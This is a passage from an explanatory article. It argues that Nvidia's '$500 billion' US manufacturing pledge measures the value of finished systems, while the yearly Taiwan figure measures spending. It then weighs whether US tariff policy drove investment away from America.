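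The $500 billion is the value of the computers that Nvidia and its partners plan to produce. It includes Nvidia's profit, the assemblers' work, and chips and memory from Asia. Barchart calls it "direct investments", the same mistake that many outlets made about Nvidia's spending in Taiwan.

| | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100 billion a year, "going to 150" | Up to $500 billion in total |
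| What it seems to count | Nvidia's payments to suppliers | The value of finished computing systems |
| Whose money or output | Nvidia's | Nvidia's and its partners' |
| Period | Every year, with no start or end date | Originally four years from April 2025; none given in December 2026 |

The $500 billion figure works out to $125 billion a year over four years, but it can't be compared directly with the Taiwan figure because it measures the value of the racks produced, not Nvidia's spending. For example, if a rack sells for $115 and Nvidia paid its suppliers $25 for the boards inside, producing $125 billion of racks a year would involve only about $27 billion of purchases by Nvidia. Much of that $27 billion would go to TSMC and other companies for work done in Taiwan, so Nvidia could count the same payment toward both figures.

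The American target has also shrunk relative to Nvidia's revenue, which was $130.5 billion in the last fiscal year before it announced the plan. Four years at that rate would have come to $522 billion, slightly more than the target of "up to $500 billion". Nvidia now expects revenue of about $1.4 trillion over just the three fiscal years from 2026 to 2028, and $500 billion is about 36% of that. Nvidia might produce more in America than it promised, but if it only meets the target, most of its systems will come from elsewhere.

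The December announcement also mentions more than 300,000 American manufacturing jobs. According to UDN, which carried the full text, that is an estimate of how many jobs all U.S. data center investment could support in 2026, so Nvidia's own plans would account for only some of them.

### Has American policy backfired?

One could see Huang's remark as proof that American policy has backfired, because the government pushed Nvidia to manufacture in the United States and Nvidia responded by spending $150 billion a year in Taiwan.

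That would be a serious failure if the money were new investment that would otherwise have gone to the United States. But Nvidia is mostly paying for chips and other goods, and in 2026 no American factory could have supplied most of them. The tariffs that began in January 2026 exempted most of Nvidia's products, and they could hardly have changed where it bought 3-nanometer chips that May, because a fab takes more than three years to build.

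There is also no sign that Nvidia or its suppliers have moved a planned American factory to Taiwan. TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans seven weeks after Huang spoke, and Nvidia has since agreed to fund testing and packaging capacity in the United States. Some of this might have happened without pressure from Washington, because TSMC says it is responding to demand from American customers. But these plans are the opposite of what one would expect if the policy had driven investment away.

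A weaker criticism, that American policy has so far done little to reduce Nvidia's dependence on Taiwan, is much easier to defend. The AI boom is increasing Nvidia's purchases there faster than TSMC can build in Arizona. The data center exemption probably adds to the dependence by keeping imported systems cheap. But ending the exemption wouldn't create American fabs any sooner, and in the meantime American companies would pay more for the same Taiwanese chips.
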